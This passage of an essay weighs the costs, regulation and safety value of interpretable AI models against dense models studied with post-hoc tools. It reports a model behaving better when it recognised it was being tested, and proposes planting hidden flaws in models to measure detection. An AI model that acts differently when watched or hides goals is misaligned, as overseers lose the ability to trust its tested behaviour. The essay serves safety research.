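The developer earns more by keeping its dense model, whether or not its rival switches to an interpretable one. Without a rule, both therefore stay dense and earn 10 each. If a rule makes both switch, each earns 11, so a developer might sincerely support a law requiring the switch even though it wouldn't switch alone.

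That support depends on the safety benefit. If each readable model saved only 0.5 units, both developers would get 9 under the rule and have reason to oppose it. Legislators might still want the rule, because accidents also hurt people who own no share in either company. But they would need evidence that the benefit exists.

The main objection is that the rule won't cover some developers. A government can apply it to every model sold in its market, wherever the developer is based, as the EU does with the AI Act. But foreign developers could still sell dense models elsewhere, and anyone could keep using open-weight models they had already downloaded. Given the gap between open and closed models in early 2026, a regulated model with a twofold penalty would still outperform these open-weight models, but one with a tenfold penalty would be no better. A rule alone could therefore make a small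 penalty bearable for developers, but a large one would need international agreement or strict limits on dense models.

Regulators would also need a standard they could check. *Interpretability as Alignment* (Sengupta, Seth and Sankarapu, 2025) argues that audits, certification, insurance and buyers' contracts could reward interpretable design even without a law, while legal mandates could align companies' financial interests with safety. It acknowledges that companies may resist to protect their intellectual property, and it warns of "explanation theater", in which a convincing account of a model fails under closer examination. For instance, if a rule required 90% of each prediction to run through concepts, the part that decides the prediction could still be in the remainder term.

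Governments find it easier to require something that already exists. In 1987 the American College of Radiology began a voluntary accreditation scheme for mammography. About half of providers applied, and about half of those passed. Congress made accreditation compulsory in 1992. After seven people died from poisoned Tylenol capsules in 1982, US regulators required tamper-evident packaging within two months, partly because manufacturers already knew how to make it. If an AI accident created similar pressure today, a government could not simply require readable frontier models, because no developer has shown that it can build one. Supporters of regulation therefore have a reason to develop the technology first, even if nobody will buy it yet.

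### Safety value beyond post-hoc tools

A developer can already study a dense model with probes, sparse autoencoders and ordinary tests of its behaviour. The safety value of a readable model is therefore only what it adds:

added value = harm prevented with the readable model − harm prevented with post-hoc tools on an equally capable dense model

Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a new model has a 10% chance of containing a serious flaw, and that tests and post-hoc tools would find 70% of such flaws in a dense model and 85% in a readable one for the same effort. Readability then lowers the chance of releasing a flawed model from 3% to 1.5%. In the example of a model that takes $1 billion to train and $3 billion to serve, a twofold penalty adds $2.2 billion. Accepting that penalty makes financial sense only if an undetected flaw would cost the developer more than about $147 billion.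 For a tenfold penalty, the threshold is about $1 trillion.

Society might lose that much in a catastrophe, but a company can't lose more than it is worth. The calculation also overstates the readable model's advantage, because it ignores that the developer could have spent the $2.2 billion on better post-hoc tools. A fair comparison would give both approaches the same budget.

The added value could be large. In *A Taxonomy of Training-Time Interpretability*, hisku argues that post-hoc methods can be incomplete or wrong, and that they can fail under adversarial pressure. Undesirable goals develop during training and may be hard to detect by the time anyone examines the finished model. Constraints during training could influence which goals develop. hisku also notes that developers already accept some loss of capability from safety training, so the relevant question is what benefit readability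 brings in return for the capability it takes away.

hisku suggests constraining only the parts of a model most relevant to its goals and leaving the rest free to use superposition. That might make the penalty much smaller, but researchers would have to know where those parts are before the model had learned anything. The essay offers no experiments on this, and the argument about timing works against readable models too. If training can hide a goal from post-hoc tools, it might also hide one in a readable model's uninterpreted pathway.

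Developers already use post-hoc tools to inform decisions about real models. Before releasing Claude Sonnet 4.5 in September 2025, Anthropic's researchers looked for internal signs that the model recognised when it was being tested. When they suppressed some of these signs, the model misbehaved somewhat more often, which suggested that its good behaviour in ordinary tests was partly due to recognising them. This would have been hard to show with behavioural tests alone. Anthropic's constitutional classifiers also use a probe to screen conversations after release. Goodfire reports that it halved a language model's hallucinations by using interpretability during further training. A readable model would have to improve on these tools to justify its performance penalty.

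Most direct comparisons between the two approaches have measured how easily people or language models can describe a network's parts. OpenAI's sparse networks have circuits about 16 times smaller than those of dense networks, and MoE-X's neurons are about as easy to describe as the features of a sparse autoencoder. Neither result shows whether the readable design would help anyone catch a dangerous flaw they would otherwise miss. Guide Labs claims steering with concepts can replace thousands of safety training examples, but its published steering tests did not include post-hoc steering of a dense model.

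A more useful experiment would test how well people can find flaws hidden in models. Researchers could train a readable and a dense model to the same level of capability and give both the same flaw, such as a tendency to write insecure code for one particular company. Teams that didn't know what the flaw was would then have equal time to look for it, with the best available post-hoc tools for the dense model. To reliably distinguish a detection rate of 70% from one of 85%, the experiment would need about 120 flaws for each kind of model. Researchers could add most of them with short extra training runs instead of training 240 models from scratch. Planted flaws might be easier to find than those that develop naturally, but the comparison would at least address whether a readable model makes flaws easier for a developer to find.

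### Readable models for research only

A developer could also train small readable models for research and keep selling dense ones. The compute penalty would then apply only to small training runs, and the developer would lose no customers. Even with a thousandfold penalty, the top of OpenAI's range, a sparse network that matched a dense one trained with 10²⁰ FLOPs would need 10²³ FLOPs. That is a thousandth of the compute of a 10²⁶-FLOP frontier run, so even the constraint with the largest compute penalty is feasible at this size.

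Such models could show researchers how networks carry out particular tasks and suggest what to look for in larger ones. They could also help test post-hoc tools. If researchers know which circuit a readable network uses for a task, they can train a dense network to imitate it and check whether a sparse autoencoder or another method finds something similar. If it does, they have a reason to trust the tool on a model that nobody can read. If a larger readable model later became worth building, the developer would already know how to train it.

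More capable interpretable models would need far more compute, however. Gao and colleagues hope for a readable model about as capable as GPT-3, which has 175 billion parameters and was trained on about 300 billion tokens. Training GPT-3 took about 3 × 10²³ FLOPs by the usual formula. If a readable model needed 100 to 1,000 times as much, it would take 3 × 10²⁵ to 3 × 10²⁶ FLOPs, comparable to a frontier training run. Better methods have greatly reduced the compute that a dense model needs to reach GPT-3's level, but sparse networks may not benefit from all of them.

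The greater doubt is whether findings transfer. OpenAI's bracket-counting circuit is some evidence that they do, because the mistakes that Gao and colleagues predicted from it also appeared in dense models. But this was one simple task, and the models were close in ability. A frontier model might do the same task differently, because it has room for methods that a small network can't learn or because superposition makes other methods more efficient. Bridges between a sparse and a dense model could help check this, but so far researchers have tried them only on small networks.

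Researchers could test transfer more widely by using a readable model to predict unusual failures in much larger dense models, and recording the predictions before running the tests. To be convincing, the predictions would have to be more accurate than those of people who had studied only the dense models. They would still cover only abilities that the smaller, readable model has. A readable model at GPT-3's level might show how a network recalls a fact, but it probably couldn't show how a frontier agent carries out a long plan or changes its behaviour in situations that look like tests.
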